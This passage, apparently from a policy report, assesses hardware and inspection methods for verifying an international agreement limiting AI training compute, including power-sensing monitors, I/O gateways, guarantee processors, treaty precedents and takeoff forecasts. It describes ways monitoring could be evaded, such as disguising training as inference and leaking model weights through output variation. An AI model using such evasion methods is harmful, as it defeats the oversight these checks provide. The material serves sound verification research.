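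With cooperative owners, a signed inventory of recent Nvidia chips might take six months to a year. Getting a rival government to cooperate is harder, as China's dispute with Nvidia over the H20 showed. On July 31, 2025, two months after the Chip Security Act was introduced, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions and American experts' claims that Nvidia's location and remote-shutdown technology was mature. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. Its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that they had no kill switches and should not have any. He contrasted such features with optional software that the user controls.

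Chinese authorities later discouraged companies from buying the H20. They also wanted to promote domestic chips, so the security concern may not have been decisive. But a proposed US tracking law was enough to prompt the summons. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reports that Beijing objected again in July 2026, when Congress moved to put the chip bills into the defense bill. Nvidia's decision to make Fleet Intelligence compulsory for some foreign customers weakens Reber's distinction between built-in controls and optional software.

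An agreement would therefore need different software from the kind now spreading, even if it did nearly the same things. Chinese engineers would want to read the source code, confirm that the version on their chips matched it, and have a say in where the reports went. That review might take months if both governments wanted it to succeed. Huawei would also have to write an equivalent for its Ascend chips, and American engineers would want to review that code just as closely.

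## Adding monitoring devices to existing data centers

Firmware checks depend on the monitored chip to report accurately on itself. A and B could rely less on the chip by attaching their own devices to each other's data centers, such as sensors on the power cables, taps on the network fibers or new cards inside the servers. Researchers have shown that a clamp-on sensor can usually detect training on a single GPU, even when the owner tries to disguise it. So far, there are only designs and separate experiments for a complete system that would account for everything a large cluster does.

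### Recognizing training by its power use

In each training step, the chip runs the model on some data, works backward to calculate how each parameter should change, and then updates the parameters. The update mostly moves data in and out of memory, so the chip briefly draws less power. During inference, when a finished model answers questions, the chip only runs the model.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) used this difference to identify what a GPU was doing. They clamped a current sensor around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 other workloads. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy on models it had not been trained on.

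They then disguised training as inference in four ways and tested each disguise on a classifier that had learned only from the other three. The classifier caught at least 99 percent of the training under three of the disguises, but only 48 to 88 percent under the fourth. Adding a test for the power dip raised detection of the fourth to at least 98 percent. The disguises also slowed training by 28 to 69 percent, so B would train more slowly even if it escaped detection.

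A classifier of this kind has to learn to recognize cheating. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead trained a monitor to recognize the declared work and flag anything else. On an H200, the monitor detected all 188 scored episodes of training hidden among inference, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

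This method depends on the reference recordings, which inspectors have to make on B's own hardware. If they leave out a type of declared work, the monitor raises an alarm whenever B does that work, so they will soon notice the mistake. If B secretly trains a model during the recording session, the monitor may later miss hidden training without any sign of a problem. The inspectors therefore have to witness the recordings. They also have to visit more than once, because in a rough check, a monitor using references from a single day wrongly flagged 29 percent of the same kind of work on other days.

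Both experiments used a single GPU, and Kimpson's test model had only 168 million parameters, far fewer than a frontier model. At one false alarm per GPU every 8.8 hours, a site with 100,000 GPUs would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour. A hidden run large enough to matter would use thousands of GPUs, so inspectors could ignore isolated alarms and look for thousands at once. This approach still needs to be tested on a real cluster. Gargiulo and Kulp expect the sensors to need physical access to the hardware and probably continuous on-site monitoring.

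### How much hidden work a power meter can rule out

Every operation uses energy, so a meter also limits how much computing can have taken place. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, worked out how tight that limit is. Suppose B declares C operations. The energy that each one needs depends on the data and the chip's settings, and ranges from r₁ to r₂. A has to accept any total that honest work could explain, so it must allow for r₂. If B actually does the declared work at r₁, it can spend the difference on hidden work. The number of hidden operations H then satisfies

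H ≤ [(r₂ − r₁)C + U] / r₀,

where U is the uncertainty about the energy used for everything except computing, and r₀ is the lowest possible energy cost of a hidden operation. The hidden work also has to fit into the time that the declared work leaves free.

In measurements, Nvidia's A100 used 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules for each declared operation and as little as 0.51 for a hidden one in a simpler number format. In the worst case, the meter could not rule out hidden work equal to 116 percent of the chip's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100 percent because the simpler format runs twice as fast. It is an upper bound, but a schedule built to match the energy use of honest work still hid at least 41 percent.

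A power meter alone therefore rules out very little hidden work. The bound falls to 5.9 percent under the tightest restrictions considered, which include letting A re-run the declared work at known chip settings to learn how much energy it needs. If the same figure held for a site with 100,000 newer chips, B could still hide the work of 5,900 of them, enough to break the example's cap in about seven weeks.

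One meter on a building's power supply would be much easier to install than a sensor on every GPU. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), the same three researchers looked for the regular rhythm of training steps in the power use of a whole data center. Their method detected training hidden in workloads declared as inference, but they tested it on simulated data. Testing it at a real data center would be a good next step, because success could remove the need for hundreds of thousands of sensors.

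### Recording what enters and leaves

The network traffic that most clearly identifies a training cluster passes between its chips and, as Koopmanschap and Barten point out, never leaves the building. Taps have to go inside. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* proposes a gateway on the links between the cluster and the outside world, which would handle each packet of data as follows:

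1. The gateway overwrites parts of the packet's header in which B could hide a message. A and B generate the replacement values jointly, so neither side controls them.
2. It holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, because B could also hide a message in their timing.
3. It computes a hash of the contents, a short fingerprint that would change if anyone altered the data, and sends A only the hash.
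4. B stores the full data. Later, A picks hashes at random, and B has to produce the matching data for a check in a separate, secure cluster.

B can use a passive optical splitter, which sends a copy of the light down a second fiber, to confirm that A receives only hashes. A can use splitters to check B's parts of the gateway. Neither side has to trust a processor the other supplied, so this approach avoids much of the chip auditing that built-in mechanisms require.

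A needs to check only a small sample of the data. If B misreports 0.1 percent of its records, 3,200 random checks have a 96 percent chance of finding at least one false record, however large the data center is. The gateway can also be fairly small. If each of 100,000 GPUs produces 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, and each token takes up about 200 bytes with its packaging, four links of 100 gigabits per second can carry all the answers. B would have to store about 3.5 petabytes a day before compression.

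The largest gap is that B could hide data in a model's answers, which vary slightly even when the operator repeats the same computation. The estimated leak is only 0.1 bits per token, but across 200,000 busy GPUs it adds up to 40 megabits per second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Making AI computations exactly repeatable would close most of this gap, and some developers have already made inference repeatable under fixed conditions.

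A gateway at the edge also can't prevent hidden training. It makes the results harder to get out, but B might be content to use a forbidden model inside the building. To detect the training, A would need taps between the chips and a way to prove from the traffic that the cluster did only the declared work. Baker and colleagues list this traffic analysis as an unsolved research problem.

### Limiting bandwidth between groups of chips

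A cruder option is to slow the connections between groups of chips. Chips that train a model together must repeatedly combine their updates, while chips that serve customers mostly send out text. Scher and Thiergart considered using network equipment to enforce a speed limit that hinders training but still lets the chips serve customers.

Suppose a group of 72 GPUs can send no more than one gigabit per second to the rest of the site. If each GPU generates 2,000 tokens per second, sending the group's answers would use about a quarter of that limit. If the group joined others to train a model with a trillion parameters, a single exchange of updates at two bytes per parameter would take nearly four and a half hours. Training alone at the speed in the example, the group would need 11 years to reach the cap on training compute.

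A bandwidth limit needs no new chip. Technicians would reconfigure or replace the network switches, and inspectors would check for extra cables. But it suits only sites that B declares for inference, because it would cripple legitimate training too. It is also weaker against reinforcement learning, because groups of chips with slow connections between them could generate the attempts at tasks and send them as text to a smaller training cluster. Developers are learning to train with less frequent data exchanges, and Harack and colleagues assume for planning purposes that they will succeed. Bandwidth limits could therefore help for the first year or two of an agreement, but A shouldn't count on them for much longer.

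### A network card that checks the rules

AI servers connect to the rest of the cluster through network cards. Petrie and Aarne consider replacing these cards the most promising way for outsiders to add a guarantee processor, the auditable chip in a flexHEG that monitors the AI chip and checks that agreed rules are followed. The data that servers exchange passes through the card, which already contains programmable processors and can read the AI chip's memory.

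Before a job starts, B would declare which chips will work together. The guarantee processors would then give encryption keys only to those chips, so that no others could read the data. During the job, each guarantee processor would keep a table of the operations performed by every chip that contributed to its data, and send the table with any results.

The table prevents double counting. Suppose one chip performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to a second chip, which performs 1,000 more and sends it back. A simple running total would reach 5,000, because the first chip would add its own 2,000 again. With a separate entry for each chip, the total is the correct 3,000. For a million chips, the table would take about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the data the chips normally exchange.

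This would give A a count of the operations behind a particular model, which the usage logs in firmware struggle to provide. B could still try to split a large run into smaller ones by feeding the results of one into the next as "new" data. To prevent this, the processors could block large amounts of outside data until an auditor had approved it or a long delay had passed. With a cap of 10²⁶ operations and a three-month delay at each restart, reaching 10²⁷ would take at least 30 months.

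The guarantee processor would repeat a small random part of the chip's calculations to confirm that the chip does what B declares. Petrie and Aarne would like the processor to have about 1/192 of the computing power of an Nvidia Blackwell chip for this. It would need accurate readings from the chip's memory, but those pass through components that B could tamper with. As of April 2025, Nvidia's confidential mode also blocked other devices from reading the memory directly, so A could not combine this check with attestation unless Nvidia changed the design.

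Amazon already fits its own network cards in Nvidia's 72-GPU systems, so a different supplier's card can work. But large operators have built their network management and encryption around their existing cards, and replacing them would be costly. The server's management module would be easier to swap because the AI chip's speed depends on it less. However, it is off the main data path, so B could more easily feed it false readings.

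### Enclosures and repairs

B could get around the new card by rewiring the server, so the card and the AI chip need a tamper-evident enclosure. One option is to embed a mesh of fine conductors in its walls and derive a secret key from the mesh's electrical properties. Cutting through a wall would change those properties and destroy the key, so the device could no longer sign its reports.

The enclosure could surround one chip, a server, a rack or the whole building. Petrie and Aarne expect larger enclosures to be quicker to design, since they don't have to fit tightly around parts that each produce up to 1,200 watts of heat. But larger enclosures would have to be opened for repairs more often, because they contain more hardware that can fail. Meta's Llama 3 training had about one interruption per 50,000 GPU-hours. At that rate, a rack of 72 GPUs would fail about once a month, and a site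 with 100,000 GPUs would have about 48 failures a day.

If every failure required breaking a seal in front of inspectors, the site would need a permanent inspection team. Spare GPUs inside each enclosure would reduce the number of openings but would mean buying hardware that sits idle. One of the first things Petrie and Aarne want to investigate is how often the enclosures would need opening. A data center operator could start collecting that data now.

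### Re-running work in a cluster both sides trust

A can't determine from hashes and sensor readings whether B described its work truthfully. To check, A needs to repeat some of the work, but B doesn't want A to obtain its models. The usual proposal is to repeat the work on a small cluster that both sides have inspected and that lets almost no information out.

Suppose A picks an hour of B's training at random. B sends the cluster the model saved at the start of that hour, along with the training data, code and settings. The cluster first checks that these match the hashes A already has. It then repeats part of the training and compares the result with the model B saved afterward. A learns only whether they match. The cluster could also test the model for dangerous abilities or confirm that the work was of a permitted kind.

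The cluster can be small, since re-running 0.1 percent of the work of 100,000 chips takes only about 100 similar chips, or two racks. But Baker and colleagues note that B could design code or data to pass such a check, and that tests to detect this still need to be researched. Small numerical differences between chips can also keep honestly reported work from matching exactly, so the cluster needs either the same hardware as B and detailed records of how B ran the job, or software that imitates B's hardware precisely.

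This cluster may take longer to get ready than any other equipment in this section, mostly for political reasons. A gateway gives A only hashes, whereas the cluster would hold both sides' most valuable secrets. Each side would want to choose the chips, examine them for backdoors, control who enters the building and approve every cable that leaves it. They would also have to agree on a location, perhaps in a neutral country. If they took six months to settle the site and the rules, six to obtain and inspect the equipment, and six to let both sides' experts attack it, the cluster would open after a year and a half. A dispute over a chip supplier could easily add months.

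Governments could save much of that time by building a trial cluster before they have an agreement and using it to check unclassified models. Any government could afford a two-rack cluster, and the engineers would learn which demands the other side won't drop.

### From person-years to calendar years

Petrie and Aarne divide the development of a retrofittable flexHEG into four projects.

| Project | Person-years | Main work |
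|---|---|---|
| Tamper-evident enclosure | 2–10 | Adapt existing methods to AI servers and have outsiders attack the result |
| Guarantee processor | 12–44 | Study existing network cards (2–4), then design an open circuit block (10–40) |
| Workload records | About 24 | Create a language for describing computations and ways to check the descriptions (20), plus translation tools (4) |
| Automated checks | 4–14 or more | Check basic rules such as operation counts (4), then harder ones such as whether reinforcement learning took place (10 or more) |
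| Total | 42–92 or more | |

The suggested budget is $10 million to $100 million. At an assumed $300,000 per person-year, salaries would cost about $13 million to $28 million. The rest could pay for AI servers, chip fabrication and attack testing.

The 92 person-years of work is equivalent to two years for 46 people, but doubling the team to 92 would not halve the time. The automated checks depend on accurate workload records, the records depend on a trustworthy processor, and the processor needs an enclosure. Much of the work can overlap, but the final tests have to wait for the parts they depend on. The projects also need different specialists, and an expert in seals can't help a chip designer who has fallen behind.

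Some steps take the same time whatever the size of the team. A newly designed guarantee processor would have to be fabricated and tested, which took 15 months for OpenTitan's chip. Reprogramming an existing network card would avoid that wait, if the card's maker cooperated and both sides could trust the card. The total also leaves out the work of combining the four parts and testing them on real AI workloads. The estimate of two to four years holds only if that work goes smoothly.

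AI could now do much of the programming. The last two projects are almost entirely software and mathematics and make up at least 28 of the person-years. If AI agents cut them to a few months, the schedule would depend on the enclosure, the processor, and the time human attackers need to look for weaknesses.

### What developers have built since 2024

*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)*, an August 2024 memo, forecast compelling prototypes by the end of 2025 if there was "a consolidated R&D effort". The goal was to bring every component to at least technology readiness level 7, which means a working prototype has been demonstrated in realistic conditions. At the time, the components ranged from level 2 to level 6.

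In a longer report from the same month, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) were more cautious, expecting the research and development to take several years. They described a proof of concept then being built from off-the-shelf parts for less than $5,000 per unit. It was meant to give other researchers a starting point, and its builders did not expect it to meet all the security requirements.

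In November 2024, flexHEG projects received about $4 million from philanthropic funders, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Future of Life Institute, and developers demonstrated an early prototype. By April 2025, a prototype could take high-resolution power measurements, which are one possible source of information for the guarantee processor, but it lacked the control over data that the full design requires. Work on a complete flexHEG appeared to have stalled by early 2026.

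The end-of-2025 forecast therefore looks too optimistic, although its condition was not met. The $4 million was less than half the minimum that Petrie and Aarne later proposed. The episode is weak evidence of how hard the engineering is, but it is a reason not to count lead time from the day someone publishes a plan.

Researchers have since made more progress on separate components than on the complete design. The two H200 experiments, which appeared in September and November 2026, both used a GPU hosted by Amodo Design, a company that offers researchers access to GPUs with sensors already attached. Power sensing has probably advanced fastest because one person with access to such a machine can do useful work.

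The network gateway exists as a design and a software simulation. The simulation handled 39 megabits per second, about 1/2,500 of the capacity of a 100-gigabit link. Speed is unlikely to be the main obstacle, since other researchers have modified packets in similar ways at 100 gigabits per second on network switches. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* estimates that a demonstration device would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

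A startup called TamperSec is also developing physical enclosures that fit existing servers, and another, Earendil, is working on hardware that destroys itself when someone tampers with it. Little public information exists about how well either would withstand a skilled attacker. AI companies may buy such products to protect their models from theft, which would help pay for the engineering. But those companies would want to keep outsiders from opening the enclosure, while A needs proof that B itself has not opened it.

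### Installing the devices

Once the devices exist, technicians have to install them. The following estimate of how long this takes is based on assumptions, not measurements from a trial. It assumes a site with 100,000 GPUs in racks of 72, which makes 1,389 racks. A crew has four people, including an observer from each side, and works five days a week.

In the lighter option, the crew adds power sensors and network taps to a rack in half a day while the rack keeps running. In the heavier option, the crew shuts the rack down for three working days to replace 72 network cards, fit an enclosure and test everything. A national fleet of 10 million GPUs is 100 times as large as the site's. The country is assumed to have 1,000 crews.

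| | Sensors and taps | Network cards and enclosures |
|---|---|---|
| Time per rack | Half a day, rack running | 3 days, rack off |
| Work at one site | 695 crew-days | 4,167 crew-days |
| One site with 50 crews | 3 weeks | 4 months |
| National fleet with 1,000 crews | 14 weeks | 20 months |

The loss of computing power would be modest. With 50 crews working, 3.6 percent of the site's racks would be off at any time, and the total computing lost would equal that from shutting the whole site for three days. Operators might object more to the risk of causing faults in a network that already worked well. A careful operator would also want a trial on a few racks beforehand and a full test of the cluster afterward, which could add two or three months at each of the first sites.

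Doubling the number of crews would halve installation times if the devices arrived fast enough. The heavier option needs 10 million network cards. A supplier making 500,000 a month would take 20 months to deliver them, so extra crews would not help unless production also rose.

Real fleets are less uniform than the one assumed here. Older servers often hold eight GPUs and use air cooling, Google's chips have their own network, and Huawei's Ascend chips need separate versions of the cards and enclosures. Engineers would have to adapt and test the devices for each major design, and small sites would require more travel per rack. China's fleet is smaller, so 1,000 crews could install the devices there in months, but only after someone had developed the Ascend version.

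Installation also has to keep up with new purchases. If the fleet doubled every nine months, it would be nearly five times as large by the end of a 20-month program, and most of its chips would have arrived after the program began. Server makers would therefore have to fit the devices at the factory from the start, so that crews only had to add them to servers already in place.

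## Inspections, seals and shutdown while hardware is developed

Monitoring devices for a whole country's chips would take months or years to develop and install. Until then, A and B could send inspectors. Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often substitute for missing technology. Even without chips that can prove their location, inspectors could visit data centers, count the chips and install security cameras to check that none leave. Scher and Thiergart think this could start immediately.

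Ansari also rates inspections as deployable now, but notes that they take a lot of labor and can't provide continuous monitoring.

### A draft treaty with deadlines

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) turns this position into a full draft treaty. The team, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wants to halt progress toward superintelligence, perhaps for decades, so the treaty's limits are stricter than A and B's. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, and runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. The treaty would cover every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025.

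Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each country would find all its covered clusters, gather them in declared facilities and hand over a register of the chips, with serial numbers where available. It would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Large data centers could stay where they are, under their current owners. Clusters of fewer than 1,000 chips would move into bigger sites, and their owners would use them remotely.

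Inspectors would then have continuous access to the declared sites. If no available method gave enough assurance about what a site's chips were doing, the operator would have to power them off, and inspectors would keep checking that they stayed off.

An appendix gives a separate target for each cluster size. The middle column below is based on a chip that performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second, 2.5 times the rate in the example of A and B.

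| Cluster size in H100-equivalents | Time a cluster of this size needs to reach 10²⁴ operations | Target for monitoring all larger clusters |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

The targets closely follow the middle column, so inspectors would reach each cluster at about the time it could finish a forbidden run that began on the first day. A and B could set their own deadlines the same way. Their higher cap and slower chips would make every time in the table 25 times as long, so they would have 29 days to reach a cluster of 10,000 chips. This reasoning fails if an owner can train one model across several small clusters.

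The appendix conflicts with the treaty text, which allows only 120 days for clusters of every size. The two-year target is more believable for the smallest clusters, since Scher and colleagues expect those with fewer than 100 chips to be hard to find. A deadline that honest governments are likely to miss would also make it harder to tell which governments are cheating.

By Day 1, governments should already be tracking clusters above 1,000 chips, preparing buildings, installing cameras and training staff. That preparation is part of the lead time, but the treaty proposal contains no estimate of how long it would take.

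A weakness of the draft is that the United States and China could each block surprise visits to their own territory. A country would have to open a suspected site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year, but only after the treaty's Executive Council had agreed by consensus, and those two countries would be the council's first members.

### Steps that need no new equipment

Much of the early work is administrative. Governments can order owners to report their chips, compare the reports with manufacturers' sales records, interview the technicians who build data centers, and pay owners who hand chips over. Satellites can confirm the largest sites. These methods won't find all of the chips that have no known owner.

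The International Atomic Energy Agency already has more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 23,000 seals at nuclear sites and monitors over 700 declared facilities, according to Scher and colleagues. That number of facilities is comparable to the estimated 335 to 1,325 data centers that draw more than 10 megawatts. A seal on a rack or a power switch shows whether anyone has opened it since the last visit.

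Inspectors could mark even old chips that have no trustworthy private key. Sandia National Laboratories' *Verification of Arms Control Treaties* (1989) describes a missile tag made of clear plastic mixed with reflective crystals. Inspectors would paint it on and photograph it under lights from several angles, recording a pattern that is almost impossible to copy.

Adapting such tools to a new setting can take years. Sandia, an American weapons laboratory, began developing underwater seals for nuclear fuel in the early 1980s, and a version for storage trays entered routine use in May 1988. Data centers are dry and easy to enter, so ordinary seals should need much less adaptation.

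Gathering the chips could be slower than counting them. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that some receiving sites might need more capacity, and 120 days is very little time to add power and cooling. Chips that will stay off need only a guarded storeroom. Gathering the chips also shortens the wait for better hardware, because technicians know where to install it. Scher and colleagues think a retrofit could take one to two years if governments are already tracking the chips.

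### How long earlier treaty equipment took

The INF Treaty is the best precedent for starting with inspectors and adding equipment later. The United States and the Soviet Union signed it on December 8, 1987, and by June 1991 had destroyed all the medium-range and shorter-range missiles it covered, according to Richter's *Implementing the INF-Treaty*. Each side could station up to 30 inspectors at one of the other's missile factories.

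Soviet inspectors began work at a rocket plant in Magna, Utah, less than seven months after the signing. They watched every vehicle that left and checked large cargo with a measuring tape and a rod, according to a history on the website of the Federation of American Scientists. By mid-October 1988, they had a working monitoring station.

The Americans wanted more elaborate equipment at the Soviet factory in Votkinsk. In 1986 the Pentagon had urgently requested a full-scale test site for monitoring factory gates, and Sandia built one in three months. But the equipment for Votkinsk was still in development or on order in January 1988. By June 1989, the inspectors were using video cameras, traffic gates and infrared vehicle scanners. That month, the Los Angeles Times (1989) reported that complex instruments had caused delays and that the United States had sometimes engaged in technological "overkill".

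CargoScan, an X-ray machine for railcars, took longest. The factory had assembled both the banned SS-20 missile and the permitted SS-25, and the Americans needed to tell which was in a closed railcar. Technicians finished installing the machine in January 1990. According to the Federation of American Scientists history, Soviet officials then objected to its data storage, operating procedures and X-ray safety. In March, three railcars carrying missiles left without a scan. Inspectors had the missile canister in one of them opened and looked inside, so in that case physical access replaced the scan. Experts from both sides settled the dispute in five days of talks, and CargoScan was working by the end of the month.

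The first routine scans came nearly 28 months after the signing. Open disagreement took up about two of those months, and development, construction and shipping took up most of the rest. This split is approximate because the two governments' technical talks also affected what equipment the Americans sent and when.

For the 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests, politics took far longer than engineering. The treaty's International Monitoring System needs 337 stations and laboratories to detect explosions. *CTBT International Monitoring System (IMS) Reaches the Milestone of 300 Certified Facilities* says that the first were certified in 2000 and the 300th in 2019, and that the remaining ones pose the hardest logistical and political problems. Scoop's *Namibia To Host CTBTO’s Integrated Field Exercise In 2026* reports that by 2025 the total had reached 307 and the treaty still lacked nine of the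 ratifications it needs to enter into force.

In the late 1970s, Sandia built an unattended seismic station for monitoring nuclear tests in under 18 months, so at least part of the technology was available long before the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. The organization that runs the treaty's monitoring network attributes recent progress in several reluctant countries to political agreements and outreach (CTBTO, 2025).

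The fastest installation came with the 2015 Iran nuclear deal. Negotiators finished the deal on July 14, 2015, and the IAEA certified on January 16, 2016, that Iran had completed the required first steps, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran Nuclear Agreement* (2016). Before then, the IAEA had installed a monitor on the pipes at the Natanz plant to measure uranium enrichment continuously. Getting results from laboratory samples had taken three weeks or longer.

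Those six months followed several years of American development and tests in enrichment plants, described in *Enrichment Measurement with the On-Line Enrichment Monitor (OLEM)* (Lebrun, Moeslinger and colleagues, 2016). A physicist who joined the IAEA in 2013 led the work of turning the prototype into a product, according to PNNL's *Next-Generation Monitor Combats Nuclear Threats* (2026). The IAEA already wanted such a monitor and sped up the work for the deal.

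| Equipment | State of development at the agreement | Agreement to working installation | Main causes of the wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet monitoring station at Magna | Simple equipment | 10 months | Shipping and site work |
| Cameras, gates and scanners at Votkinsk | Test site built in 1986 | 18 months | Development, shipping and construction |
| CargoScan at Votkinsk | In development | Nearly 28 months | Development and construction, then about 2 months of dispute |
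| First test-ban stations | Earlier seismic stations existed | 4 years | Starting a worldwide network |
| 300 of 337 test-ban facilities | Same | 23 years | Logistics and politics in host countries |
| Enrichment monitor at Natanz | Prototypes tested | 6 months or less | Final engineering and installation |

Iran's monitor was ready much sooner than CargoScan mainly because it was closer to completion when the agreement was reached. An AI workload monitor today is more like CargoScan in early 1988, with promising parts but no complete system that has worked at a real site. If A and B signed now, the INF timetable suggests that inspectors would arrive in about seven months and the first specialized instrument in two years or more. A and B could shorten the wait for instruments by building and testing them before signing.

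The time politics would add depends on how many countries are involved. A treaty between two governments that both want it to work should be closer to the INF case. A worldwide agreement that needs access to small clusters in dozens of countries could leave some sites unfinished for a long time, as happened with the test-ban network.

### Why a data center is harder to check than a missile factory

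Sandia designed its missile inspection gates to catch rocket motors about 2 meters across and 9 meters long, so guards could ignore pedestrians and small vans. An AI chip fits in a backpack, so guards at a data center would have to search everyone. An owner who smuggled out three chips a day would have more than 1,000 in a year. Guards would also need to account for every faulty part, because a chip that leaves as scrap may still work. The draft treaty therefore counts a broken chip as a working one until officials have certified its destruction.

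A bigger difference is that permitted and forbidden computation look alike from outside. Iran had agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 percent, and the monitor at Natanz could measure the enrichment level in the pipe. CargoScan could distinguish banned missiles from permitted ones because their dimensions differed. Chips training a forbidden model sit in the same racks as chips running models for customers, and use the same cables and much the same power, so an inspector standing beside them can't tell which are which. Sensors and network taps may eventually solve this problem, but researchers have not yet shown that they work on a large cluster.

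Scher and colleagues would combine several partial checks, including declarations of workloads, reruns of some of the work, and slower connections between groups of chips. They consider it much easier to verify that nobody is training a new model than that an existing model isn't doing dangerous work. In August 2025, they thought existing models were probably too weak for everyday use of them to bring superintelligence much closer. That assumption is out of date, since AI now does a growing share of the leading developers' research. Inspectors would therefore have to check some of the work that the treaty was meant to leave alone.

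### Secrets, inspectors and idle chips

Foreign inspectors could learn valuable secrets, but the risk depends on what they are checking. Inspectors who count chips need to see the racks and serial numbers. Approving a medium-sized training run under the draft treaty would require access to all the code and data, which are among a developer's most valuable property. Inspectors would work on site under supervision and could not take storage devices away. These rules would stop bulk copying, but an expert could still remember a clever training method.

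The draft would allow more automated checks and fewer foreign visitors at military and intelligence sites. Scher and colleagues admit that other parties might see this as unfair. These are also the sites A has most reason to worry about, so B should have to accept stricter limits on how the chips there can operate in return for the privacy.

The number of sites would make inspections difficult mainly if they had to cover small clusters. Under the INF Treaty, the United States trained 20 teams for the initial inspections, and American teams covered 129 sites in 60 days, according to the Federation of American Scientists. At that pace, 50 to 200 teams could visit every data center above 10 megawatts in two months. There may be 10,000 to 30,000 sites above 0.1 megawatts, and visiting them all within 100 days would take roughly 900 to 2,800 teams. Counting chips may also take longer than counting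 missiles, which would require more teams.

Continuous monitoring needs more people. Stationing thirty inspectors at each large site, as at Votkinsk, would require between 10,000 and 40,000 inspectors. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has two resident inspectors per commercial nuclear plant, a ratio that would require only 670 to 2,650, but those inspectors work in their own country and don't have to assume that the owner is a hostile state. The number needed is probably somewhere in between. Inspectors for simple tasks can be recruited quickly. The American contractor at Votkinsk won its contract in June 1988 and had its staff working on the inspection team by mid-September. People who can judge a training run are much scarcer, and AI companies compete for them.

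Shutdown avoids most of these difficulties. Inspectors don't need to see any code, and they can use a power meter, a few seals and cameras to confirm that a site is off. Koopmanschap and Barten consider complete shutdown reliable even when other monitoring leaves doubt, because the operator can cut power to every chip in a building from a single point.

The energy calculation used to look for hidden work on running chips shows why this is so much easier. When a site declares no computation, most of the uncertainty disappears, because there is no honest work for hidden work to imitate. The hidden operations H can't exceed

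H ≤ U / r₀,

where U is the unexplained energy and r₀ is the least energy an operation can use. Suppose a site that is meant to be off draws 1 kilowatt that nobody can explain. At the lowest figure measured on an A100, 0.51 picojoules, that is enough for about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, and reaching A and B's cap would take some 160 years. Newer chips need less energy, but even a fivefold improvement would leave more than 30 years. Inspectors would still have to look for generators and secret cables that bypass the meter.

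This certainty requires leaving equipment idle. Scher and colleagues acknowledge costs to industry but don't estimate the lost revenue. As a rough guide, an H100 bought for $30,000 and used for five years loses $6,000 in value each year. Powering off a million of them would waste $6 billion a year, not counting the income they would have earned. The country with more chips would lose more, so the United States would probably object more strongly than China.

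Sites that can be verified would keep running existing models, and governments could compensate the owners of the rest, which partly answers the objection. Owners would also have a strong reason to help, since each month they delayed the inspectors or the monitoring devices would be another month without income. That makes shutdown a useful default while the hardware is unfinished, but the shutdown could also become a reason to leave the agreement if development took years longer than promised.

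Shutdown is also easy to reverse. If B expelled the inspectors and restored power, a site with 100,000 chips could reach the cap in about three days of computing. The broken seals would alert A, but A would have very little time to respond. Destroying the chips would give A far more warning but cost much more. A cheaper precaution would be to remove the network switches from idle sites and store them in a third country, so that B would have to replace them before the chips could train a large model together.

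## Lead times set against modeled takeoff durations

Inspectors and seals could support an agreement while engineers develop verification hardware, but how long the engineers have depends on how quickly AI improves. Several groups have modeled takeoff, and their estimates of its length range from a few months to many decades, mostly because the pace of AI progress is uncertain and partly because the groups use different milestones.

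### The AI 2027 forecast

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a scenario called AI 2027 in April 2025. Its takeoff begins with a superhuman coder and ends with superintelligence. A superhuman coder is an AI that can do the coding in AI research as well as the best human engineer, but faster and cheaply enough to run in many copies.

In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) first guessed how long human researchers would need to get from one milestone to the next with a fixed supply of chips. They then simulated how much AI would shorten that time. They thought people would need about four years to get from a superhuman coder to a superhuman AI researcher, one that also matches the best humans at choosing and interpreting experiments. AI would make research 5 times as fast at the start of that step and 25 times as fast at the end, cutting the four years to about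 four months. The remaining two steps would take people 19 and 95 years, but by the end AI would make research 2,000 times as fast.

If the superhuman coder arrived in March 2027, the median date for superintelligence was April 2028, 13 months later. The 80 percent range ran from June 2027 to after 2100. It is wide because nobody knows how hard the later steps are. The range for how long the last step would take people working without AI was 2.4 years to a million years.

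The forecasters replaced this model in December 2025, so its 13-month estimate is mainly of historical interest. The AI 2027 scenario has held up fairly well. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) judged in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that real progress had been 70 to 90 percent as fast as in the scenario.

### The AI Futures Model and its 2026 updates

The newer model, in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), starts with the Automated Coder, an AI that can replace a leading developer's entire coding staff. The next milestone is again the superhuman AI researcher, which makes human researchers obsolete. The last is superintelligence, defined as AI that, at virtually all cognitive tasks, outperforms the best humans by twice as much as they outperform the median professional.

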